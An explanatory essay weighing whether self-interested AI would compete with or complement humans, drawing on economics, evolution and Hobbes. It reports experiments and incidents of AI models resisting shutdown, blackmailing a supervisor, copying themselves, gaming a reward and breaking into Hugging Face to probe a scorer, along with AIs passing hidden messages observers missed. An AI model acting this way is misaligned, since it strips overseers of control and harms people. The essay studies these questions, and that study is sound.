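# Complementary or competing interests between humans and self-interested AI

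## What does it mean for humans and machines to have complementary or competing interests?

Two parties have complementary interests when each gains from the other's existence or activity, because each supplies something the other needs. They have competing interests when one must go without what the other gets. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) use both ideas to predict how machines pursuing their own goals would treat people. The novelist Samuel Butler raised this question as early as 1863 in his essay "Darwin among the Machines".

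One view is that machines whose material role complements ours would threaten us less than other people do. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, argues that mutual benefit is likelier than rivalry because people supply AI systems with energy, raw materials, chips and networks rather than compete with them for these things. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber makes the comparison with other people in a BCG interview, *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. He argues that beings collaborate and compete mainly with those who share their goals, which for future AIs would mean other AIs. The opposing view is that machines that want the resources we live on would threaten us directly. *Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics* (2025) describes "survival-driven" AI agents and humans as two species competing for finite resources under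 survival of the fittest.

Both answers could be right, since they concern different machines in different circumstances. Much of the disagreement comes from using the same word to mean different things, so it helps to define the terms before weighing the answers.

### The terms

A self-interested AI is an AI system that acts as if it had goals of its own, whether or not it is conscious or has feelings. Mohseni (2026) uses the same minimal definition in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*. He treats a population's preferences as a summary of what its members reliably do, and assumes only that AI systems behave as though they had goals and that these goals can differ from the ones their developers intended. An AI that only serves its user is not self-interested in this sense. If two people send AI agents to buy the last ticket to the same concert, the agents compete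 only because the two people's interests conflict.

Humans and machines have competing interests in the strict sense only if both want the same rival resource and there is not enough of it to satisfy both. A resource is rival if one party's use prevents the other from using it at the same time, as with a hectare of land or a kilowatt-hour of electricity. A mathematical proof is not rival, since any number of people and machines can use it at once.

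*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) says that in "the vast majority" of real strategic interactions, the parties' objectives are neither identical nor completely opposed. A farmer and a plough horse, for example, have both complementary and competing interests. The farmer needs the horse's work and the horse needs the farmer's care, but land used to grow hay for the horse can't also grow wheat for the farmer.

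Biologists call a relationship mutualism when both parties do better than they would without each other. The term refers to results and does not imply friendship or equality.

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system cares how humans fare or what they want, though usage varies. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, describes value alignment as programming an AI so that its values match those of humanity. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, call an AI "aligned" when it uses some of its own resources to provide a service to humans, whatever its reason. An AI could be aligned in this sense because helping people benefits it. It cares about people, in the same as-if sense in which it has goals, only if it gives something up for their sake when nobody is rewarding or threatening it.

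Superintelligence means an AI system far more capable than the best humans at nearly every task. Richards and colleagues define it more narrowly, as an AI generally better than humans at almost any *cognitive* task. Their case for mutual benefit relies on this difference, because a system that out-thinks everyone may still be unable to dig ore or repair a power line.

### Different inputs, mutual need, and care

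Arguments that people and machines could get along tend to conflate three claims: that they need different inputs, that they need each other, and that they care about each other. Any of these claims can be true without the others.

People need food, clean water and breathable air, while a data centre needs electricity, chips and cooling. Having different needs gives humans and machines less to fight over, but it gives neither side a reason to keep the other alive. They can still compete if their needs depend on the same resource and one side's use leaves less for the other. For example, people may need a field to grow wheat when machines need it for solar panels.

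Mutual need gives a reason for restraint, and Butler based his optimism on it. In the essay, which reappears in *A First Year in Canterbury Settlement With Other Early Essays*, he supposed that machines would treat us kindly because "their existence is as dependent upon ours as ours is upon the lower animals". People would become to the machine what the horse and the dog are to us, and would probably live better than in their "wild state". His list of well-treated animals also includes cattle and sheep, so the comparison is less comforting than he made it sound. He did think that our use of meat had, on the whole, added to the animals' happiness, and he noted that machines could not eat us. But in the passage that The Marginalian (2022) quotes, he expects the dependence to last only until the machines' own "reproductive organs" have developed.

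Richards and colleagues argue that a superintelligence would presumably recognise that it depends on us and seek to preserve us, as we have reason to preserve the plants that make our oxygen. They picture a single far-sighted agent, whereas Lo and Zhao picture a population of competing AI lineages (families of related models) with nobody in charge of the whole. If one lineage uses some of its resources to help people, they thrive and have more support to give. But every lineage can draw on that support, including those that did nothing. The helper has used up resources that its competitors kept, so over time it loses ground to them. In much the same way, a fishing fleet can empty a sea on which every boat depends. Lo and Zhao conclude that dependence favours helpful behaviour only when people direct their support towards the systems that helped them. So inferring that AIs will look after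 us because they need us seems to require either one agent in control or some way of rewarding the machines that help.

Caring about something is different from needing it. A mine owner needs a coal seam without caring what happens to it, and a family may keep an old sheepdog out of affection long after it has stopped herding. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence would kill us. The book's online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 5*, gives two central replies to people who hope for better. The first is that AI would not need us, because humans are not the most efficient solution to almost any problem. The second is that AI is unlikely to care about us even a little. Someone who expects a good outcome does not have to refute both. If AI cared enough about us, it would not have to need us. Strong and lasting need might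 also make up for a lack of care, though that depends on the terms people could get.

### The no-interaction baseline and the disagreement point

Whether those terms leave a party "better" off, as the definition of mutualism requires, depends on what they are compared with. Mohseni distinguishes two standards. The no-interaction baseline is how well a party would do if the other did not exist, and the disagreement point is how well it does if the two fail to reach terms. Mutualism uses the no-interaction baseline, but bargaining guarantees a party only its disagreement point, which can be much lower.

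Suppose two parties would each have 10 units of goods if they lived apart, which is their no-interaction baseline. The stronger party can destroy 6 of the weaker party's units without losing any of its own. If they fail to agree, it does so, leaving the stronger with 10 and the weaker with 4. These are their disagreement points. The stronger party offers peace in return for 5 units, and the weaker accepts, so the stronger ends with 15 and the weaker with 5. Both do better than they would have without a deal, and no goods are destroyed, but the weaker party has only half of what it would have had if the two had never met.

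The weaker party can end up worse off than it started even if the stronger party doesn't make a greedy offer. The standard solution in bargaining theory, proposed by John Nash, selects the deal that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over their disagreement points. With 20 units to divide and equal bargaining power, the weaker party gets 7 and the stronger gets 13. Each gains 3 over its disagreement point, but the weaker party still has 3 fewer than the 10 it started with. Under the same rule, cooperation would have to raise the total from 20 to 26 to bring the weaker party back to 10. With any larger total, the relationship would be a mutualism despite the threat. Whether the weaker party gains therefore depends on how much the two can produce together as well as on what the stronger could do to it.

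Failure to agree need not mean war. In Mohseni's account, it means only that the parties stop cooperating, and people could then end up worse off because machines outbid them for land, energy and materials. A peaceful deal can also leave one party badly off. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* defines conflict as any outcome of a mixed-motive interaction where another outcome would make one party better off without making the other worse off. By that definition, the deal that leaves the weaker party with 5 involves no conflict.

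Mohseni's baseline for people is their position before AI. The baseline for the AI is what it could produce with all the resources and no human contribution, not how it would fare if humans had never lived, since nobody would then have built it. Mohseni also declines to treat the pre-AI world as the right moral standard, since a division can leave both sides above their baselines and still seem unfair. If cooperation produced 100 units and people received 11, both sides would be better off than at their baselines, but many people would still call the division unfair.

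### Four possible relationships

With these standards in hand, it is possible to sort the ways in which people and self-interested machines might live side by side.

Mutual benefit means that both parties are better off than they would be without interacting. Richards and colleagues expect this while people run the mines, power stations and chip factories. The benefits can be very unequal, and the case of Butler's domesticated humans would count as mutual benefit if they really did live better than before.

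In avoidance, each side keeps away from the other because it would lose more from contact than it would gain. Hikers and bears mostly live like this. Both sides stay near their baselines, slightly worse off for the effort of keeping away. Avoidance protects people only if the machine can get what it wants elsewhere or if people have leverage, which is the ability to withhold something the other side needs or to make it worse off.

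Indifference means that the stronger party takes no account of the weaker. Schmidhuber finds this reassuring, because being smarter than ants does not make us set out to kill them, and there are still many more ants than people. Soares starts from much the same indifference but reaches the opposite conclusion. He said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs do not care about us and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". Whether indifference harms the weaker party depends largely on what the stronger party is building and where. People who care nothing for ants leave a colony deep in a forest unharmed, but they may destroy one on a building site without ever learning that it was there.

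Humans and machines have competing interests when both want the same rival resource and there is too little of it for both. In the numerical example, every unit that one side gains beyond its 10 would come out of the other's holdings. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) compares AIs to an invasive species that could out-compete humans, who would have little left to offer them. Competition does not require hatred. It differs from indifference in that each side's access to the resource depends on what the other does, so threats and bargains can affect the result, whereas an indifferent machine has no reason to negotiate.

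Two parties can have several of these relationships at once, such as trading one resource while competing for another. The mix can change as the stronger party becomes more capable.

### What decides between them

The two sides concede more to each other than their conclusions suggest, and their remaining disagreement is mostly about facts. Richards and colleagues, who wrote when GPT-4 was a leading model, allow that a superintelligence might decide that people were superfluous or a drain on resources if mining, shipping, power generation, chip-making and the logistics behind them were all fully automated. Mohseni, who argues the pessimistic side, allows that an AI able to get what it wants without taking anything people have would leave them at their baseline.

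One question is whether AI systems act on goals of their own. Heylighen thinks present language models do not, in which case the interests to examine are those of whoever directs them. If some machines do have such goals, how they compare with other people depends on how much of the danger people pose to one another comes from wanting the same things. Ecologists have also recorded how dissimilar species fared when they shared a place.

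Whether the interests of humans and machines compete depends just as much on physical facts, including whether they draw on the same land, power and water and whether the supply grows fast enough for both. Even abundance would not rule out competition with a machine whose goal is insatiable, meaning that more resources would always advance it. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. It suggests that a wide range of machines would want what people have.

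What people can offer or withhold also matters. A producer has a comparative advantage in a good when it gives up less of other things to make that good than other producers would. This can leave the weaker party with something to sell, but the price must also cover a person's living costs. A machine that could take instead of trade would compare that price with what it would lose by taking, including through any damage people could do in return. All of this can change with dependence, the share of a machine's output that would be lost without human labour, institutions and infrastructure. In Mohseni's model, once that share reaches zero and people can no longer impose serious losses on the machine, only its care for them keeps them as well off as they were before AI.

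## Do AI systems have interests of their own?

A machine can have interests that compete with ours or complement them only if it acts as though it wants something. Researchers disagree about whether AI systems do, and much of the disagreement is about where their goals come from. Some think a machine has only the goals people give it. Others expect competition to favour machines that serve themselves, whatever their makers intended. Still others think language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, absorb human values from their training text and so never pursue one goal to extremes.

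### Goals that people set

Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, is probably the best-known defender of the view that machines have only the goals we give them. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), a Scientific American article, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue that AI has no survival instinct because it never had to evolve. Animals got their goals from natural selection, which built a drive to survive into even the simplest nervous systems, whereas an AI can serve whatever goals we choose. In their view, intelligence only supplies the means to a goal, and people confuse it with the drive to dominate because the two went together among our primate ancestors. They add that this drive seems more closely tied to testosterone than to intelligence. Male elephants often fight for dominance, while female Asian elephants live in close groups with no clear hierarchy.

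LeCun has not changed his mind, although he expects superintelligence to come from something other than language models. In February 2026 he told a conference in India, "Machines will only desire domination if we hardwire it into them," and added that of course we wouldn't do that, according to ThePrint's *Why 'Godfather of AI' Yann LeCun isn't worried about LLMs developing superintelligence* (2026).

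LeCun's argument is a good reply to the view that intelligence brings ambition with it. *The Selfish Machine*, by Boudry and Friederich (2025), summarizes the optimists' position that an intelligence that evolved in a distant galaxy might threaten us, but one we made ourselves would not. The argument is weaker on whether developers will succeed in giving AI the goals they intend. The website Human Progress makes a similar case, but only for "properly designed" systems, whose goals are conditional and under outside control. Much of the dispute between the two sides is over whether developers can reliably build such systems. LeCun's "we" would also have to include everyone who builds AI, and *Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics* predicts that criminal groups will build agents for trafficking and fraud.

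### Goals that competition selects

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues that AI is subject to natural selection. He starts from three conditions set out by the geneticist Richard Lewontin: individuals must vary, later individuals must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. These conditions don't require genes, so anything that meets them can evolve.

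AI systems plausibly meet the conditions for natural selection. They vary because companies, armies and private users want agents for different purposes, with different limits on what the agents may do. Each generation resembles the last because developers base new models on old ones and imitate their rivals' successes. Customers also adopt some models far more than others.

Hendrycks then argues that selfish variants will spread fastest. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and a rival tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The rival's agent may rarely break the law, but it can do so when that is profitable, so it will tend to earn more. An agent that a firm has built into its daily operations is also harder to switch off than one it hasn't, so it is more likely to still be running next year. An agent that merely looks useful can spread too.

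Competition weakens the human checks that might stop this. Firms that leave more decisions to AI outperform cautious ones, and after months without a serious mistake they stop reviewing its work. People then have less and less say in which variants survive. AI generations could also be extremely short, so the process might run much faster than biological evolution. Hendrycks allows that unprecedented coordination between countries and firms could hold the competition back.

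Hendrycks uses "selfish" to describe behaviour, not motives. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, which frees the mothers to mate again. They don't do it in order to spread their genes, but the behaviour spreads because it has that effect. This fits the as-if sense in which a self-interested AI has goals, but Hendrycks stretches the word further. He says that when an AI automates a task and leaves someone jobless, this is often selfish behaviour without intent. But it is the employer who gains in that case. The software is only run in more copies, and it need not do anything to stop the employer from replacing it with a cheaper product. The fact that a model spreads doesn't show that it protects its own position. Hendrycks's argument supports that conclusion only for models whose resistance to replacement helps them spread.

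His own examples suggest that a lot depends on what customers reward. Microsoft made some websites work only with its browser, Internet Explorer, and stopped users from removing it. People still abandoned Internet Explorer once it became slow and insecure, and Google's Chrome spread because it served them better. By contrast, TikTok's competitors copied its addictive short clips, which spread without doing users much good. Buyers who can't check an AI's work may end up selecting for the appearance of good work, much as a farmer who weeds by hand tends to leave the weeds that look most like the crop.

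### Values learned from human text

Heylighen also thinks that natural selection produces selfishness, but argues that current language models have undergone a different kind of selection. A living thing has to keep rebuilding itself from food and energy, or it dies. Evolution has therefore given animals many internal signals, such as thirst, pain and disgust, that steer them towards what keeps them alive. A language model doesn't have to maintain itself. If the electricity fails, the model stops, and the data centre's staff restart it. Developers and users keep models that please them, so if anything the selection pressure is towards flattery. In Heylighen's terms, language models have "acquired preferences" rather than inherent values.

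Those preferences come largely from human writing. A model builds an answer a few words at a time by choosing a likely continuation of the text so far. Most authors write things their readers find acceptable, so acceptable continuations are usually more likely. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a superintelligence told to make paperclips turns everything into paperclips, including people. Heylighen argues that a language model asked to design the most productive paperclip factory would never suggest human bodies as a raw material, because nothing it has learned makes that a plausible next step.

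He also doubts that any intelligent agent could run on one overriding goal. To find the action that best serves that goal, it would have to compare every possible sequence of events. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns has 30^60, or about 4 × 10^88, possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe, and real life is far more open-ended. Intelligent agents therefore need many partial values to decide what to ignore, and these values limit one another.

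This seems to rule out a perfect maximiser, but a machine could be single-minded and dangerous without being perfect. Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, could examine only a tiny fraction of those sequences, and it was built only to win. Heylighen would presumably answer that chess is a closed world with fixed rules, and that such a narrow machine would be helpless outside it. That is a fair point about Deep Blue, but it applies less clearly to a system that combines broad knowledge with strong pressure to achieve one measurable result. Heylighen himself warns that such pressure leads AI systems to exploit loopholes.

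The argument from human text can also support opposite conclusions. People have written many thrillers in which a cornered character lies or makes threats, and many stories in which a computer turns on its crew. A model that continues text plausibly may continue these stories too, so its likely behaviour depends on what sort of story it seems to be in.

Heylighen makes one large exception, for AI agents that could copy themselves with variations. If the ones that copied themselves best became the most common, they could evolve values that conflict with ours and might then compete with people for electricity, for example. Heylighen and Hendrycks both think that selection for the ability to spread would produce selfish machines. They differ mainly on whether people will keep choosing which systems survive.

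### Altruistic and survival-driven agents

*Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics* treats this difference as a matter of design. It describes an altruistic agent as a tool whose owner decides when to switch it on, supplies its energy, maintains it, eventually scraps it, and receives the benefit of its work. A survival-driven agent gives priority to keeping itself running. It seeks energy, improves its own workings, holds its own resources, and might form organisations with other agents of its kind.

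"Altruistic" is a slightly misleading label because it describes only whom the agent serves. An agent that helps one company win a contract is altruistic in this sense, no matter how badly the losing bidder does. Like the agents sent to buy the last concert ticket, it isn't self-interested.

*Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics* describes a city deciding whether to clear a green space for a large charging station. Self-aware agents that run on electricity would not need fresh air and would benefit from more places to recharge. An agent built to promote human welfare might weigh the long-term benefits to residents, while one built to maximise short-term economic gains would probably favour the station for its revenue. Residents could therefore lose the green space either to an agent seeking its own survival or to one built only to make money for the city.

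According to the paper, survival-driven designs will probably remain uncommon because they would be risky and not very useful. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo gives a supporting reason in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026). In his view, a machine that really cared about existing would have to maintain itself as a body does, with its survival always somewhat in doubt. It would then put its survival ahead of its work. He suggests that such a robot, if asked to go to Mars, might say the trip is too risky and tell the person asking to go instead.

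Few customers would want to pay for that, but they might well pay for some of its components, such as persistent memory, independence, and the ability to find resources without asking. *Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics* predicts that demand for autonomous, self-improving agents may turn today's goals into something more like needs. It also recommends research on designs that would let agents develop needs of their own, which seems at odds with its claim that survival-driven agents will stay rare.

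### Experiments on shutdown and replacement

An AI system with a drive to survive might resist being switched off. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, thinks this has already happened. In a July 2025 lecture, he described a chatbot that copied itself to another server after discovering that researchers planned to replace it. He took this to show that it did not want to be shut down.

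Quanta Magazine compared the story with transcripts of a test by Apollo Research, a group that evaluates AI systems. The researchers had instructed the model to advance renewable energy "at all cost" and to treat nothing else as important. They then gave it a fictional email saying that the company was shutting the model down because the company no longer wanted to promote renewable energy. In this test, the model was following its instructions. Hinton told the magazine that he had relied on a different document, Anthropic's published description of its Claude 4 model, so the transcripts don't establish what happened in the case he had in mind.

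Hinton's wider argument, which doesn't depend on that one case, is that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to form subgoals will realise that it must survive to achieve the goals we gave it. This is a form of instrumental convergence. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell replies that people don't behave like this. Someone who goes to fetch you a coffee doesn't first gather all the resources in the world and make sure that nobody can stop them.

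Anthropic's best-known experiment involved blackmail. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher Thorstad describes how Claude 4 could work out from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 pm and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. A version of Anthropic's write-up in the appendix to *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reports that models from every major developer in the tests showed at least some willingness to do harmful things of this sort, and that Anthropic knew of no such case outside experiments at the time.

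The result matters to anyone thinking of giving a model access to their email, since it shows that training had not reliably ruled out blackmail. It is much weaker evidence of a lasting wish to survive. The emails supplied a threat, a deadline and a secret, so the model may have been following a familiar thriller plot. Stronger evidence of a stable interest would be the same behaviour in unrelated tasks and under different wordings, including ones that tell no story.

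An experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research comes closer to this. They asked thirteen leading models to solve a series of maths problems, and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer further problems. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

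Those figures depend heavily on the instructions, which makes them less alarming. The researchers had asked the models to finish a task and had given them no reason to think that shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. When they told the models to comply with shutdown requests, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3. Grok 4 still resisted 72% of the time, and 67% when the researchers made clear that it should comply even if this interfered with its task. Its resistance fell to 2% only when they told it that shutdown took priority over everything else.

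Google DeepMind's interpretability team later ran a version of the test on three leading models. Resistance disappeared when the team explained how the models should shut themselves down. It also disappeared when the team told the models that they would be wiped and replaced with a more capable system. A model that cared about its own survival ought to have resisted more on learning that it faced deletion. The models instead behaved as if they had been unsure which instruction to follow and the explanation had helped.

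Thorstad thinks that the original study is a poor basis for expecting AI systems to resist shutdown when the stakes are catastrophic. It covered a single task in which nobody could be hurt, and Grok 4 accounted for most of the resistance. He suggests that the results for the other twelve models might even count against widespread resistance. That seems a little generous, because o3 and GPT-5 also resisted most of the time until someone told them not to, and the most capable models resisted most. The models also date from 2025, and developers have since released much more capable ones. Still, adding one sentence to the instructions can almost eliminate the resistance, so it looks more like a misunderstanding than an interest in avoiding shutdown.

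### Conflict without a drive to survive

An AI that cares about its task can work against people's wishes even if it doesn't care whether it survives. Thorstad describes a proof by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about agents that can affect the chance of someone pressing their off button. Such an agent will try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen while it stays on, and will press the button itself if it prefers what it expects after shutdown.

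Suppose an agent cares only about how many problems get solved. It expects a total of 10 if it stays on and 4 if someone switches it off, and the chance of shutdown is 50%. If it does nothing, the average is 7. If it can reduce the chance of shutdown to 10%, the average rises to 9.4, so it interferes. Now suppose a faster model would take over after a shutdown and bring the total to 12. Doing nothing would give an average of 11, and reducing the chance of shutdown to 10% would give 10.2. If the agent can instead raise the chance to 90%, the average is 11.8, so it tries to get itself switched off, even though its goal hasn't changed.

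The proof assumes, among other things, that the agent cares only about results and doesn't mind interfering with the button. Real agents needn't be like that. Thorstad's dog would rather eat what he has found on a walk, but he drops it when asked. Developers might similarly train an AI that generally prefers to continue its task but prefers to stop once someone asks it to. The GPT-5 and o3 results suggest that this can work, at least with maths problems.

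Scores can cause similar trouble. Hendrycks describes an AI whose developers wanted it to win a boat race but rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. It learned to circle through the same three targets, crashing into other boats and setting itself on fire, and never finished the race. An agent with an instinct for self-preservation would presumably have avoided the fire.

Something similar may explain a far more serious incident. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a brief independent investigation in August. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have carried out the attack mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

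If METR is right, the agents' main motive was to get information about their score, not to survive or accumulate resources. That information mattered to them, in the as-if sense, because of the evaluation they were in. They were not competing with Hugging Face for it, since one party can have knowledge without depriving another of it. The episode looks more like indifference than competition, as the company's interests apparently did not matter enough to the agents to stop them. This reading is tentative, because motives are hard to establish even for people, and METR said only how things seemed.

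An AI's motive may not matter much to the people it harms. Mitchell, who doubts that today's systems have desires, told Quanta Magazine that letting them act freely with access to your bank account could be catastrophic even if they were only playing a role. But the motive affects what might prevent the next incident. Clearer instructions or a better scoring system could be enough for an agent that is pursuing its task too hard. A machine that valued its own survival would still have a reason to resist after people corrected the task, and they would then have to bargain with it or keep it under control.

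## Why might machines threaten people less than people threaten each other?

If some machines do come to act on goals of their own, they will join more than eight billion people who already do. Some writers expect the machines to be the less dangerous of the two. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People fight mostly over things that they all want, such as land, food, mates, status and safety from one another.
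2. A self-interested machine would want few of these things.
3. An agent that wants fewer of the things we want has fewer motives to harm us.
4. So a self-interested machine would have fewer motives to harm us than other people have.

Each premise is somewhat plausible. A machine has no use for a person's food, spouse or political office. But the conclusion is only that machines would have fewer motives to harm people, and one strong motive can be enough to lead to a killing. To conclude that machines would be less dangerous, we must also assume that how dangerous an agent is depends mainly on its motives, and the record of human violence gives some reason to doubt that.

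### How often people kill each other

The global homicide rate in 2024 was 5.1 victims per 100,000 people, down from 5.9 in 2015, according to the UN Statistics Division's *Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026*. In a population of about 8.2 billion, that is roughly 420,000 homicides. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated about 458,000 for 2021, or 52 an hour.

Wars and other organised violence kill fewer people in most years. PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, put the number at 188,000 for 2024, using data from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program. It rose to about 244,600 in 2025, according to Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026). About 76,500 of them died in one-sided attacks on civilians and 14,500 in fighting between groups such as drug cartels. The remaining 153,600 or so died in conflicts involving at least one state.

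The 2024 figures add up to about 600,000 deaths, or one person in every 13,500. This total is rough. UNODC's *Intentional Homicide* (2026) counts gang and terrorist killings as homicides, so some deaths probably appear in both sets of figures. Other deaths must go unrecorded.

The total also leaves out deaths caused by carelessness, because UNODC counts a killing as an intentional homicide only if the killer meant to cause death or serious injury. Road crashes kill more than a million people a year, and few of the drivers wanted anything their victims had.

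Shared wants also cannot explain why people kill so much more in some places than in others. In 2024, the homicide rate was 19.3 per 100,000 people in Latin America and the Caribbean and 0.9 in Eastern and South-Eastern Asia. People in both regions want food, land, partners and respect, yet the first rate is more than twenty times the second. According to the UN report, organised crime and gangs affect Latin America and the Caribbean more than any other region. This suggests that opportunity and whatever normally restrains people also matter a great deal.

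### Hobbes's three causes of quarrel

In *Leviathan* (1651), the philosopher Thomas Hobbes named three main causes of quarrel. Competition leads people to attack for gain, distrust for safety, and glory for reputation.

Glory seems the least likely of these to carry over to machines. Hobbes meant people who fight over a word or a smile they take as contempt. UNODC's category of interpersonal homicide would cover many such cases, since it includes revenge killings and killings over disputes between neighbours. A machine that doesn't care how its neighbours rank it would have no such motive, but it might still find a fearsome reputation useful. If it dealt with thousands of people, punishing one of them could discourage the rest from crossing it, which is partly why gangs punish informers. A language model trained on human stories might also imitate an insulted man.

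Machines wouldn't fight us for food or mates, but they might want the same electricity, land or metals, depending on how much there is and what they are trying to do. People also kill when they aren't competing with the victim for anything. UNODC has a separate category for homicides committed during another crime, where the killer's aim is to complete the crime or escape detection. A burglar, for example, might kill a witness just for being in the way. A machine could have the same reason to kill if people might obstruct its goal, whatever that goal is. The claim that people fight mostly over things they all want therefore leaves out the violence that would carry over to machines most easily.

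Distrust could be worse between people and machines than between people. Two parties that want nothing the other has can still fight if each fears that the other will strike first. People can switch machines off, and a sufficiently capable machine could disable people, so each would have a reason to fear the other. Thornley's proof about shutdown suggests that even an agent that cares only about solving maths problems could have a reason to interfere with its off button.

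We would also find such an agent hard to read. *Taking the AI's Perspective*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that when we predict even very different people, we rely on how much all humans have in common. We know roughly what a stranger will do if we raise our hands and back away. A machine trained on our writing might understand that gesture perfectly well while we had little idea what it would do next.

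Fear of machines could start a war between people. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, a chapter in an online book about cooperation, considers a government that believes a rival will soon have an AI able to take over the world. The government has a reason to attack before that happens, even if such an AI is impossible.

I know of no statistics that sort killings by Hobbes's causes, so it is hard to say how much safer a world without glory would be. A gang killing over a street corner may involve all three causes. People also kill because of differences, as in the hate crimes that UNODC counts under social prejudice. A defender of the argument from difference could reply that this violence usually accompanies a struggle over land, jobs or power, and that religion or language only marks the sides. That may often be true, but people still seem to find it easier to kill those they see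 as unlike themselves.

### The case for getting along with unlike minds

Schmidhuber now finds the difference between AIs and people reassuring, but he used to stress conflict. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, from around 2011, he called the likelihood of badly made AI wiping us out "low for the next few months" and said that attempts to make sure there are only friendly AIs seemed doomed. He argued that once somebody published a practical recipe for self-improving AI, many users would give their AIs many different goals, often partly in conflict with human ones. The laws of physics and the supply of resources would then determine which goals helped AIs to multiply and dominate, and the survivors would decide in hindsight which values were good.

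His later interviews are calmer. Besides telling BCG that AIs will mostly be interested in each other, he has said he expects them to leave. Axios' *Computers to be smarter than man by 2050, says AI expert* (2017) quotes his prediction that they will "march out to where the resources are" and colonise the Milky Way within a couple of million years. The Hindu's *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), an interview published the same week, has a headline that seems to suggest the opposite. But interest isn't always good for its object, as with the fruit flies that biologists experiment on.

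The early and late answers are more compatible than they seem. In both, the AIs want resources and deal mainly with other AIs. The later answers add that most of the resources are elsewhere, so his reassurance depends as much on where the resources are as on how AIs differ from people. People would be safe partly because of distance, as ants deep in a forest are safe from builders.

"Sharing a goal" is also ambiguous. Two doctors who want the same patient to recover share a goal and work together, but if they both want to run the hospital, they want the same thing and only one can have it. Machines with goals unlike ours would have less reason to compete with us for jobs or titles, but they might have just as much reason to compete with us for electricity.

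Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), makes a more political case. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* reports a talk in which he compared calls to control AI with attempts to control people through speech restrictions, tariffs and sanctions. He thinks fear drives both. He would prefer "decentralized cooperation", in which people or machines pursue different goals to their mutual benefit. In the abstract of another talk, *The future of AI*, he says the politics of AI parallels the politics of people.

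The parallel works well for agents of similar strength. A baker and a customer can trade because the baker would rather have the money and the customer would rather have the bread, and neither has to care about the other's plans. But Sutton admitted that humans often "suck" at cooperation.

Sutton's own forecast makes the parallel harder to maintain. In *Richard Sutton*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that AI or AI-enhanced people will inevitably succeed ordinary humans. He gave four reasons: no government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and over time the most intelligent agents will gain resources and power. He wants such changes to be voluntary rather than imposed on people. But if the most intelligent agents end up with most of the power, they will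 largely decide whether anyone else gets a say.

Sutton's argument is stronger when he talks about people. He told Patel that humanity's record isn't very good and that most of us already have no influence over who controls the atom bombs. Patel agreed that being like us guarantees little, since the Nazis were human too, but concluded that we should care a great deal about the values of whoever comes next, whether people or machines.

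To keep humans and AIs cooperating, the Foresight Institute wants to extend to AIs the arrangements that already let people with different aims work together, including contracts and institutions that check one another, as under the US Constitution. On this view, nobody would have to decide what AIs should value, and an AI that wants to survive and gain resources is not a problem if it can do so only through voluntary cooperation. As long as each agent is a small part of the whole, it has an interest in upholding a system that lets it benefit from everyone else's work.

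The institute acknowledges that its argument could fail if one agent grew nearly as large as the rest of the world. The argument therefore depends on no machine being strong enough to take what it wants, whether or not machines want the same things as people.

### What holds people back

The people most likely to want what you have are also like you in other ways, and that similarity restrains many of them. A machine might lack both the motive and the restraint.

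Sympathy is part of this restraint. Most people hate to see someone in pain, and they feel ashamed when caught breaking a rule. The Foresight Institute adds that people's emotions show, which limits their ability to fake their motives, and it thinks these limits account for much of civilisation's stability. It describes a study by de Witt and colleagues in which an AI giving investment advice had damaging inside information about Microsoft that it was not supposed to disclose, though it was free to talk about the weather. When asked about investing in Microsoft, it mentioned clouds on the horizon. Human observers didn't understand this, but another AI decoded the warning.

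AIs may also be able to trust each other in ways that people can't. The institute suggests that AIs could inspect each other's source code to check whether a partner would keep a promise. That would reduce distrust between machines, but it could leave people outside the most reliable alliances.

People are also roughly equal in strength. Hobbes thought that even the weakest person could kill the strongest, by stealth or with help. He saw this equality as a source of conflict, because people with similar abilities have similar hopes of getting what they want. But it also means that nobody is safe without laws, so even the strong, who can be attacked in their sleep, have a reason to accept them. A machine that doesn't sleep and has copies running in several countries may lack that reason, because its weaker neighbours might never be able to reach every copy.

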